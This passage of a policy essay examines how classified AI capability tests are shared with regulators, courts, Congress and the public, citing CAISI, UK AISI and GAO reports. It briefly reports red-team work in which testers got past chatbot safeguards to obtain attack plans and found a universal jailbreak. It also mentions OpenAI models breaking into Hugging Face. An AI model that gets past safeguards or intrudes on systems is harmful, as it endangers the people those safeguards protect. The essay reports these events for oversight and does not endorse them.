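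Liu's proposal is meant to check the federal decision, not to inform other regulators. It could also help them if the assessor wrote an unclassified letter stating that the tasks were sound, the scores were correct and the result supported the label. A regulator with both the letter and the certificate would have assurance from two bodies, but it would still not know that the danger lay in controllers.

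### A public threshold with secret tests

De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government has published technical limits, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. US rules control many products whose symmetric encryption uses a key longer than 56 bits. An exporter can check its product against that limit without knowing why the government chose it.

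A model's hacking ability is harder to measure. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one gives it better tools or words its requests more cleverly. In the export example, the reasons for the limit are secret, but the company can do the measuring itself. With a secret AI test, the measurement is secret too, so a developer or regulator who hasn't seen the tasks learns little from a published figure such as "at least 50 of 100 tasks".

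De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and a public screen based on computing power or capability. Laws in California and Illinois already use such a screen, applying to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer can calculate this number before training, and a regulator can check it against records. De Mooy warns that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because developers can train more efficiently or add abilities after training with little extra computing.

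A better threshold would describe the ability in words, for example "takes over a simulated water plant without expert help in at least half of its attempts". Outsiders could then debate whether half is too high, and a regulator could hire someone to build an open test of the same ability. If a model passed the secret test and failed the open one, the regulator could ask about that specific discrepancy. The testers would say that the secret method is stronger, but the secret test might instead be faulty.

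For most regulators, a published threshold and a certificate backed by an assessor's letter seem to be the best combination, because no one at the regulator needs a clearance and there is a written record for a court. Getting an officer cleared is worth the effort for an agency that may have to take a model off the market or warn a particular industry.

### Acting on evidence the developer cannot see

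Suppose a regulator uses its power to order the developer in the invented test to hold back its model because the model is good at attacking controllers. The total score of 60, the threshold of 50 and the label are unclassified. The controller score and the attack are Secret. Courts have not settled what the regulator would owe the developer, but they have dealt with secret evidence in other settings.

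*Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) is the closest American case. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks, restricted the projects, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell them. Neither CFIUS nor the president gave Ralls the evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls had property rights in the projects, and that due process required the government to notify it of the official action, give it the unclassified evidence behind the action and let it rebut that evidence before taking those rights away.

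The court did not require the government to show Ralls classified evidence, and it did not review the President's judgement that the purchase was a threat. It also left open whether executive privilege protected some of the unclassified material.

Under that standard, the developer would receive the total, the threshold and the label. It might reply that a score of 60 is only modestly above 50 and that its safeguards are good. The regulator could read this reply and reject it because of the secret controller score. That would probably satisfy *Ralls*, even though the developer had never addressed the real reason.

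The Classified Information Procedures Act sets a stricter test for criminal trials. Under section 6, once a judge rules that a defendant may use classified information, the government can ask to substitute a summary or a statement admitting the relevant facts. The judge must allow this if the substitute gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense". If no substitute meets that test and the government still refuses to disclose the information, the judge can dismiss the charges or impose a lesser penalty, such as deciding the disputed issue against the government.

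The controllers summary gives the number of tasks, the score and the general technique, so it might pass this test if the developer wanted to argue that the danger was exaggerated. It would fail if the developer wanted to argue that the tasks were faulty, because nobody can show that from a summary. The regulator would then have to disclose more or decide the case without the controller result. No regulator has to meet this demanding standard, because the Act covers only criminal cases, but its wording would still make a useful rule for a regulator that wanted to treat developers fairly.

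*Home Secretary v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned British control orders, which restricted where terrorism suspects could go and whom they could meet. The suspects could not see the secret evidence. Security-cleared lawyers called special advocates argued for them, but generally could not discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, followed a ruling of the European Court of Human Rights and held that suspects must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions, a minimum lawyers call the "gist". The government may withhold details and sources, but it may not rely decisively on secret evidence if it discloses only general assertions.

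In the invented test, "your model is too dangerous" would be a general assertion. The gist would be that the model is unusually good at taking over industrial controllers when a user splits the task into parts. The official marked that fact Secret, but under *AF (No 3)* the government would have to disclose it to the developer or stop relying on the evidence, however strong the reasons for secrecy. If the government disclosed it, the developer could tell the special advocate which safeguards to ask about, though the advocate would probably need a cleared engineer to understand the answers.

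British courts require a gist of secret evidence in only some cases. The Court of Appeal required one for Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that the Treasury had cut off from Britain's financial sector, so companies can benefit from the rule. But in *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the Supreme Court did not require one for an immigration officer who claimed that the withdrawal of his security clearance was discriminatory. A developer facing a ban on its main product looks more like the bank than the officer. The AI Office would face a related problem in the EU, whose highest court said in *Commission v Kadi* (2013), a sanctions case, that judges must consider how far non-disclosure weakens secret evidence.

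### Why a voluntary scheme probably escapes these rules

Probably none of the three would govern the voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409. The Classified Information Procedures Act does not apply because nobody is on trial. *AF (No 3)* does not bind American agencies, and even in Britain a voluntary test would not normally decide anyone's legal rights. *Ralls* is the hardest to exclude, but it depends on the government taking away property, and a developer whose model gets the label can still legally sell the model. The label might damage the company's reputation, but in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) the US Supreme Court held that harm to reputation alone does not trigger due process.

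The answer could change if the label began to have consequences. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become standards that everyone is expected to meet. If a state fined a developer for releasing a covered model, or a federal agency refused it a licence, the developer would have a stronger claim to receive notice and see the evidence. A binding order such as the June 2026 suspension is closer to *Ralls*, although the government could argue that nobody has a property right to serve foreign customers.

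A state regulator that acted on a certificate alone would be in a particularly weak position, because it could not hand over evidence it had never seen. If a judge asked why it believed the certificate, it could offer little more than the threshold and the assessor's letter.

Regulators could promise developers more than the law requires. De Mooy proposes that each review end in one of a fixed set of outcomes, such as release with conditions or a delay of limited length, and that the model go ahead if time runs out with no decision. She also proposes that any restriction come with a stated way to have it lifted and a right of appeal to a different authority. The developer in the invented test, for example, could have the restriction lifted by passing a retest on new controller tasks, with the passing score announced in advance. It would then know what it had to achieve, even if it never learned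 how the testers had beaten the first version.

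## Briefing legislators

From the day they take office, members of the US Congress can read secret test results without a clearance, which a regulator's officer might wait more than six months to get. But the agency that holds a result has considerable influence over whether a member sees it, and members may not repeat what they read to the colleagues and voters they have to persuade.

### How members see secrets

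Members of Congress get access to classified information because they were elected, without a background investigation. House members must swear not to disclose it except as the House allows. Members of either chamber must still have a need to know, and in practice the executive branch usually decides whether they do.

Unlike members of Congress, their staff need security clearances, and most cleared staff work for committees rather than individual members. Senators may therefore have to attend technical briefings on AI models without their AI advisers.

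Members of Congress read classified documents in secure rooms in the Capitol complex. They leave their phones outside, and any classified notes generally stay in the room or in a committee's safe. A week after a briefing on the hypothetical test, a member might remember that the model was good at attacking industrial controllers but forget whether the safeguards were on.

In extraordinary circumstances, the law lets the President limit notice of a covert action to the "Gang of Eight", who are both parties' leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. An AI test is not a covert action, but administrations have limited briefings on other sensitive subjects to the same group.

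More often, an agency briefs only the intelligence committees. Intelligence agencies must keep these committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. It is unclear whether the NSA's tests of American companies' models count as intelligence activities.

Congress can reach more readers by requiring an unclassified report with a classified annex. This works only if officials put the findings members need in the unclassified part. In the invented test, officials could meet this requirement by writing that they had "found capabilities of concern" and putting everything else in the annex, but the unclassified part would not help a member decide anything.

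### What a member can do next

A senator who has read the full report can question the testers in a closed session and ask why they marked the controller score Secret. She can also draft a law based on what she learned. But a bill that suddenly required water companies to disconnect their controllers would suggest what she had read, and she could not explain its urgency in public. Congress sometimes avoids these problems by attaching a classified annex to an intelligence bill. Members can read the annex in a secure room before they vote.

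A legislator can also ask the agency to declassify the finding. If it refuses, a member of the responsible committee can take the request to the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President but cannot overrule an agency.

The intelligence committees can vote to release classified information, and the President then has five days to object. If he does, the full House or Senate can decide. The House committee used this procedure in January 2018 for a memo on FBI surveillance, and the President approved the release four days later. Negotiating a release is usually slower. The Senate committee voted in April 2014 to seek the release of a summary of its report on CIA detention, and the public got a redacted version in December. The committees that handle most AI bills do not have the power to release classified information.

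The Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting, and the Supreme Court later held that the courts could not question him about it. A senator who announced the controller score on the Senate floor would have the same protection. But the Senate could discipline or expel her, and agencies would probably stop briefing her. The protection would not cover a private leak to a reporter.

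### Why the authors of AI law may see less

Each testing body answers to different committees:

| Body | Main committees that oversee it |
|---|---|
| NSA | Intelligence and Armed Services, in both houses |
| NNSA | Armed Services, in both houses |
| CISA | House Homeland Security; Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| CAISI | House Science; Senate Commerce |

AI bills often go to the commerce and science committees. These committees can invite the NSA's director to brief them, but the director has less reason to accept because they do not authorise the agency's programmes. They also tend to have fewer staff cleared for intelligence. The members who decide whether testing should be compulsory may therefore know less about the results than colleagues who have no part in drafting the law.

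CAISI's public reports partly made up for this, because any member could read them. In June 2026 administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models internally.

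### Briefings in 2025 and 2026

Most of the publicly known briefings on frontier models came from companies or outside experts, not government testers. The House Homeland Security Committee was the most active audience. It held a public hearing on AI, quantum computing and cloud security on 17 December 2025, and then several private sessions, according to *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026) and *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models* (News, 2026).

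| Date | Audience | Briefers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2026 | House Homeland Security members of both parties | Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | How others can copy advanced models, and how sensitive technology crosses borders |
| April 2026 | House Homeland Security members | Not named in the report | How jailbroken models could help with school shootings or bombings |
| 23 April 2026 | House Homeland Security staff, in separate classified sessions | OpenAI and Anthropic | New models' effect on the security of critical infrastructure |
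| Late July 2026 (planned) | Lawmakers and the administration | Sam Altman of OpenAI | The next generation of models |
| 16 September 2026 (planned) | Senators of both parties | Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra | The dangers of AI |

*OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported the plan for July. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) first reported the September session, which Senator Bernie Sanders organised. Hinton is a pioneer of the technology behind current AI models, and Tegmark is a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Cotra had investigated the July attack in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

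After the classified sessions in April, members revealed little about what they learned, and an aide described only the general subjects, which included alleged Chinese copying of American models. The reaction to the demonstration of jailbroken models was much more specific. Representative August Pfluger watched someone type questions and get dangerous answers, and he could talk about it afterwards. He called what he saw "very scary" and said AI needed guardrails. A demonstration with harmless substitutes might also let members see and discuss a secret cyber finding, although it would not show them how often the real attack works.

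Briefings from AI companies are a poor substitute for the government's findings. A developer can explain its own tests, but it chooses what to show and has a stake in the laws that legislators pass. It also may not know what the NSA found.

On 14 September the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the testing framework, technology exports to China, and the defence of hospitals, water systems and other infrastructure. According to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), his statement gave no date for the briefing, and there is no public sign that it took place. It would have included the members of the commerce committee, but with three large subjects and up to 100 senators in the room, few could have asked more than one question about AI tests.

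In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) object to private sessions in general. They criticise the nine closed AI forums that Schumer held in 2023, which gave technology executives unusual access to senators and left no comprehensive official record. They think this secrecy contributed to the failure of several AI bills, because neither the press nor the public understood the need for them. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

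Their objection is strongest for meetings that are private but not classified, such as those forums, because senators could have held the same discussions in public. When some findings are classified, a committee can still question officials in public about how many models they have tested and how developers learn the results, then hold a closed session for details they cannot discuss openly, such as a secret attack. The intelligence committees already hold both open and closed sessions for their yearly hearings on threats to the United States.

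### Letters to the administration

Members of both parties have asked for more information. Republican Senator Ted Budd wanted CAISI and the NSA to work together and CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to the Treasury Secretary on 5 August about oversight of unreleased models, after the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents at Anthropic (Office of Sen. Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). In September, Republican Todd Young warned the White House about AI attacks on hospitals and electric grids (Gold, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*, 2026).

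The most detailed request was a letter that five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) sent to six senior officials on 3 August. The senators asked nine questions and requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Schiff's office published the letter.

They asked which agencies and officials judge a model's risk, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. They also asked what legal authority the government relies on when it tells a developer to change a model, even informally, and how it records such demands. They argued that the administration should answer because Congress had delegated the export control powers used against Anthropic and should be kept informed of their use.

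None of the nine questions asks for a test score or a method, so the benchmark's secrecy is a weak reason not to answer them. Parts of an answer might still be classified.

Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, according to the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), and Gillibrand sits on both the Intelligence and Armed Services Committees. If anyone in Congress had received a full account, it should have been these two senators. They were still asking which agencies did what, so perhaps they had not received one. Or they may have known some of the answers and wanted a version they could repeat.

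The framework was still secret on 6 October, when two Democratic senators asked about the industry's influence on it, as Gold reports in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026). Neither the administration nor the senators appear to have published any reply.

Congress has had no more success in getting public answers about CAISI's missing reports. On 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask why CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

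The Democrats who wrote these letters were in the minority, which limited what they could do if officials did not reply. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) admitted in an August letter about an unrelated research programme that they could not compel an official to testify. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Their committees will then be able to issue subpoenas. Officials would find a subpoena harder to ignore than a letter, though the administration could fight it in court and it would not declassify anything.

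### Bills that would require reports

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would deal most directly with classified tests. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. The Energy Department would run a programme that included classified tests of the most advanced models, and developers could not release such models without taking part. The department would give developers formal reports on the risks it found, a step that Executive Order 14409 does not guarantee.

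Congress would receive less detail. Within about a year, the Energy Secretary would send it a recommendation for permanent federal oversight, based on what the programme had learned, and would update the recommendation later. This might help members write a law, but they would not learn from it about a dangerous model in time to act. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, one of the committees that would have had less access to the secret results.

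Incident reporting bills cover problems that occur outside government tests. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have had NIST work with companies and others on a voluntary system for reporting AI incidents. Individual reports would have gone into that system, not directly to Congress. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

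In September 2026 senators of both parties were working on a bill to make companies test for catastrophic dangers and report them, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. They had not published a text. That month, with the House about to leave for the election campaign, ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders asking for quick action on AI oversight. They argued that Congress could not rely on companies to choose which incidents to make public, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

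*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals that were available by early December. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and Representative Lori Trahan had revised her FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Government staff would do the testing under the SAFE AI Act, while the other two bills would rely on independent organisations.

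Any of the three bills could give the commerce and science committees a better view of test results, because those committees oversee the Commerce Department. To guarantee this, the bills would need to include a duty to report findings to the committees, mainly in unclassified form. Bills from the current Congress that have not become law by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

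Money is a further constraint, because a small centre would struggle to write a separate public account of every test. When the House Science Committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act in June, supporters of CAISI tried to add funding for CAISI, but a House rule's $20 million ceiling stopped them, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### The British Intelligence and Security Committee

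British MPs do not get access to secret intelligence just by holding a seat, so Parliament relies on the Intelligence and Security Committee, which has nine members from its two houses. The Prime Minister nominates them, and each house appoints its own. They can see highly classified material and have a lifelong duty of secrecy.

The committee reports to Parliament in public. It first sends each report to the Prime Minister, who can remove material that would harm the intelligence agencies' work but must consult the committee. The published report must state whether anything was removed, and the committee marks deleted passages with asterisks. Readers of an American tear-line often can't tell where material was removed.

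This is still too slow for a decision about a model's release. The committee sent its report on Russia to the Prime Minister in October 2019, and the public got it in July 2020. A general election and the wait for new committee members to be appointed caused part of the delay.

UK AISI does not clearly fall within the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee. The Justice and Security Act 2013 gives the committee oversight of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. A separate agreement with the Prime Minister adds intelligence and security work in the Cabinet Office, Home Office and Ministry of Defence. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is not among them. The committee has complained that the government has not extended the agreement to newer security teams in other departments.

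If GCHQ supplied the tasks for a hacking test, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could ask GCHQ about them, but it would have a much weaker right to question UK AISI about the result. The House of Commons science committee can question UK AISI but normally would not see GCHQ's secrets. Britain therefore has much the same split as the United States between legislators who can read the evidence and legislators who oversee the testing institute.

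### A model briefing request

The five senators asked for an unclassified reply with an optional annex, which is a good pattern to follow. But they asked about nearly the whole policy and did not tie their questions to a particular vote. A committee is more likely to get a useful answer if it says what it has to decide and asks for facts that officials can release without revealing a method.

Suppose the Senate Commerce Committee is considering a bill to make cyber testing compulsory. Its chair could write:

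> **To the Director of the NSA, the Secretary of the Treasury and the Director of CISA, 1 February 2027.** On 17 March the committee will vote on whether developers must submit their most advanced AI models for cyber testing before release. Please answer these questions about testing under Executive Order 14409. (1) How many models have you tested, and how many were covered frontier models? (2) How many of the covered models could an attacker have misused with the developer's normal safeguards on? (3) How many developers of similar models declined to take part? (4) How many developers received enough information to attempt a repair before release, and how many repairs worked when you retested the model? (5) How often has a retest changed a model's label, and has anyone outside the NSA checked the scoring? Please do not include test tasks, attack methods or model names. By 26 February, please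 send an unclassified reply that the committee can publish, with any classified detail in a separate annex. If you cannot release an answer, please name the official who decided this, give the reason in general terms, and say when that official will review the decision. The committee also requests a closed briefing for members and cleared staff in the week of 1 March.

Each answer could change the vote or the bill. If almost every developer already takes part in testing, making it compulsory would add little. If developers rarely learn enough from the tests to fix their models, the committee should add a duty to share findings, because more tests alone would mostly produce more labels.

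Only a few companies build such models, so officials would have to check whether a number could identify one of them before releasing it. If reporters had already named every developer but one as a participant, "one declined" would identify the remaining developer. The agencies could answer "fewer than three" in public and put the exact number in the annex.

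## What the public is told

Members of the public cannot see classified findings or question the director of the NSA, so they know only what agencies and companies choose to publish. Some of that is detailed, such as how many hacking puzzles a Chinese model solved in a government test and under what settings. But if the government tests an American model in secret, the public may never learn that the test took place.

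### Four public accounts of tests

In May 2026, a month before officials told it to stop publishing, CAISI released an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It ran nine benchmarks in five subjects and listed the scores beside those of named American models. On a set of 285 hard hacking puzzles, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 at 32%, level with OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini and far behind GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI disclosed in a note that it had estimated DeepSeek's figure from a sample of the puzzles. It also published its settings, its computing limits and the formula it used to combine the results.

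In the formula, a model's chance of solving a task depends on the gap between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and every 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time. The combined figure doesn't show that the two models were almost level in mathematics, but CAISI also published the separate scores, which do.

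UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was due to release the model's weights. In one test, models tried to write exploits (working attacks) for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Because the institutes reported the number of attempts, readers can work out that this result is consistent with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

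The institutes did not name the strongest American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives those models' average overall score as 76.2%, which could hide one very strong model among several ordinary ones. Readers could still make a good guess at the names. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 did best on the same simulated network in a separate comparison of open and closed models that UK AISI published in July.

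Developers sometimes describe government tests of their models. Anthropic disclosed that government testers had found a universal jailbreak that standard detection tools could miss. A universal jailbreak is a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many kinds of request. According to CyberScoop, the flaw was so severe that Anthropic rebuilt its whole safeguard system instead of patching it.

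GAO, Congress's audit office, released the fourth account, *Artificial Intelligence*, on 18 November 2026. Its investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and all four gave usable help with planning an attack.

| | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Anthropic's account, from CyberScoop | GAO on four chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task type | Nine named benchmarks | Writing exploits and attacking a simulated network | Getting past Claude's safeguards | Planning a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid |
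| Score | One for each benchmark | 32%, and 17 of 32 steps | None | Usable help from all four in under 12 hours |
| Baseline | Three named American models | One named Chinese model, an average for unnamed American ones, and human hours for the network | None | None |
| Testing conditions | Settings and computing limits | Computing limit, number of attempts, and which models had safeguards off | Testers had deeper access than usual | Safeguards on, spring 2026 |
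| Threshold | None | None | None | None, though experts judged whether the plans would work |
| Method | Described, with some tasks private | Described, with some tasks private | Kinds of attack only | Kinds of attack only, with prompts withheld |
| Remedy | None | None | New safeguard system | No recommendations, but the companies describe later improvements |
| What a reader could decide | Whether the model is good and cheap enough for a job | Whether a weakly defended network needs urgent work | Whether the company acted on one serious fault | Whether safeguards need stricter rules, but not which chatbot to use |

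None of the four accounts gives a score at which a model becomes too dangerous. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the federal programme has such thresholds but that they are classified. A reader can therefore rank models without knowing which would worry the government. Only Anthropic described a repair in its own account, and that account has the fewest figures, so an outsider cannot judge how well the repair worked.

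### The Government Accountability Office tests

GAO did the work at Senator Maggie Hassan's request. It chose four platforms using survey and web traffic data, then randomly assigned two to a mass-casualty bombing scenario and two to a scenario of an attack on the grid, according to MeriTalk (2026). The investigators used consumer versions from that spring, which Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Safeguards on all four responded, for instance by refusing requests, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

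GAO called the attack plans "largely viable", although they contained mistakes. One proposed date did not match any scheduled event, and some maps were wrong, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO accepted that many of the details were already on the internet, but it was more worried about speed. The plans took hours to produce with the platforms' help and "could have taken weeks or months" otherwise, according to GAO's comments in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026).

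Anthropic objected that GAO had no baseline. Nobody planned the same attacks with an ordinary search engine, so the tests cannot show how much the platforms helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate.

GAO labelled the platforms A to D in its detailed findings instead of naming them. Names would not have shown which platform was safest, because each faced only one scenario, all four failed, and GAO agreed that it had run too few trials to compare them. But an employer choosing a chatbot might want to know which company suspended an investigator's account, though only after the testing had ended, and which two removed parts of the chat histories, possibly by mistake.

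GAO also withheld its prompts. A GAO official gave safety as the reason, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). OpenAI still replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. It may have received the requests from GAO or found them in its own records, since the investigators had used its ordinary service. Either way, its uncleared staff could work with the exact wording while the public could not, an arrangement that classification makes very difficult. However, outsiders cannot confirm OpenAI's result without the same prompts.

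### The halt to CAISI's reports

The request that CAISI stop publishing came about a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, though CAISI continued testing internally. The Wall Street Journal's report, which Hindustan Times reprinted, describes a struggle over who should evaluate models. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and they resented the growing influence of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. White House officials also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The report relies on unnamed sources for all of this. A White House spokeswoman replied that the entire administration was "working closely together".

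The halt was only partial. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but quotes a stock market value from 17 July, so CAISI probably finished or revised it later. The 21-page report gives scores for three named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and notes which safeguards were off. The institutes published their joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it on 12 August, but did not say in it whether officials had withdrawn their request.

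Both July reports are about Chinese open-weight models, but this is weak evidence of a new rule, because CAISI's public evaluations had centred on Chinese models before the halt too. It evaluated DeepSeek's earlier models in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November of that year. Officials may have allowed the July reports because they endangered no agreement with an American company and showed American models ahead.

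In November, after the centre had been renamed CAISSI, AP still described it as no longer publishing its research. Two former officials told AP anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement is hard to check because it may leave no written record of who asked for a change to a draft.

The centre also had no permanent head. A former Anthropic researcher became director in April, but the White House asked him to resign within days. His replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, though AP gave no example of an altered finding. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

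### Reasons to stay silent

A published weakness can guide attackers. In its July report, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing an exploit. Criminals could learn from this that the free model might be useful, but they could also find out by downloading it. A hospital with two computer staff has more need of the published finding, because it is unlikely to test every new model. Withholding a finding makes more sense for an unreleased closed model, because the testers may be the only people who know about the weakness. Even then, there is less reason to withhold it once the developer has fixed the weakness.

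Officials may also fear that publishing results will expose the test. CAISI avoids much of this risk by publishing scores without the tasks. It keeps PortBench, a test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, private but publishes every model's score on it. For its test of cyber safeguards, it disclosed the number of requests (30) and the kinds of activity they covered, but not their wording. Repeated retests can still reveal something about hidden tasks, whether or not the agency publishes the results.

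The third worry is that companies will stop cooperating. CAISI depends on them for versions of their models with safeguards switched off, and they can leave a voluntary agreement. So far there is little sign that they will. In June, after CAISI had been publishing for months, OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a severe fault. But CAISI had not published an unflattering report on an unreleased model from either company, which would test their goodwill much more. An agreement could prepare for such a report by giving the developer a fixed time to comment and make repairs, but no veto. GAO printed the four companies' replies with its findings so that readers could weigh the objections.

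### Reasons to publish

Outsiders can find errors in a published report. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the exploit test, but the joint report two weeks later gives 24%. The testers may have used different settings, or one figure may be wrong, and anyone who compares the two can ask about the difference. Outsiders cannot inspect private tasks or repeat GAO's tests without its prompts, so a cleared assessor would still have to check those parts.

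Publicity may also push companies to fix faults. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests, and Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, promised an early hearing on AI risks. The report's effect is hard to separate from ordinary progress, since developers release new models every few months. Anthropic made its larger repair after working with government testers, which suggests that a private warning can be enough for a company that takes the fault seriously. Publicity is more useful against a company that ignores the warning, but publishing before the fault is fixed puts users at risk. GAO published its report about half a year after its tests, which gave the companies time to act but left users uninformed in the meantime.

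Supporters of publication also hope that it will protect findings from political editing, a problem NIST has already had. In October 2024, about 40 researchers in a two-day exercise that NIST ran with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence found 139 new ways to get past the safeguards of several AI systems, but NIST never published the report. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said that NIST held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration, and a former employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under Biden too. Secrecy rules were probably not the obstacle, since the exercise took place at a conference with company representatives in the room.

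Publication gives only partial protection, because officials can still choose which models to report on and how to present the results. CAISI announced its 2025 DeepSeek evaluation under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks". A rule that binds the agency before it knows the results would help more. CAISI followed such a rule for DeepSeek V4 when it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so that it could not drop any that gave inconvenient results. It could also commit to a publication date beforehand.

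The benefit to users is easier to see. A business that reads the DeepSeek V4 report learns that the model cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive across all seven. People who defend networks can plan around UK AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But readers can draw the wrong conclusion. Someone who sees only a headline about chatbots planning terror attacks will not learn that GAO never measured how much the chatbots helped. Agencies can reduce this risk by putting the main limits next to the main result. UK AISI and CAISI did this for the simulated network, stating that it had no active defenders and that its designers had left a route open for attack.

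### Announcing a review without its result

A company can take credit for a federal review while the finding stays secret. CBS News reported that Sam Altman called Astra's review "productive", which customers could easily have taken to mean the government had approved the model.

Suppose the government reviews 20 models and finds serious faults in eight. If every company announces its review, customers learn nothing about the result from an announcement, and 12 of the 20 announced models, or 60%, have no serious faults. If the companies with good results all announce their reviews and half of the others stay silent, 12 of the 16 announced models, or 75%, have no serious faults. An announcement is then slightly reassuring, but one announced model in four still has a serious fault. Customers learn as little from a company's silence as a regulator does from a missing certificate.

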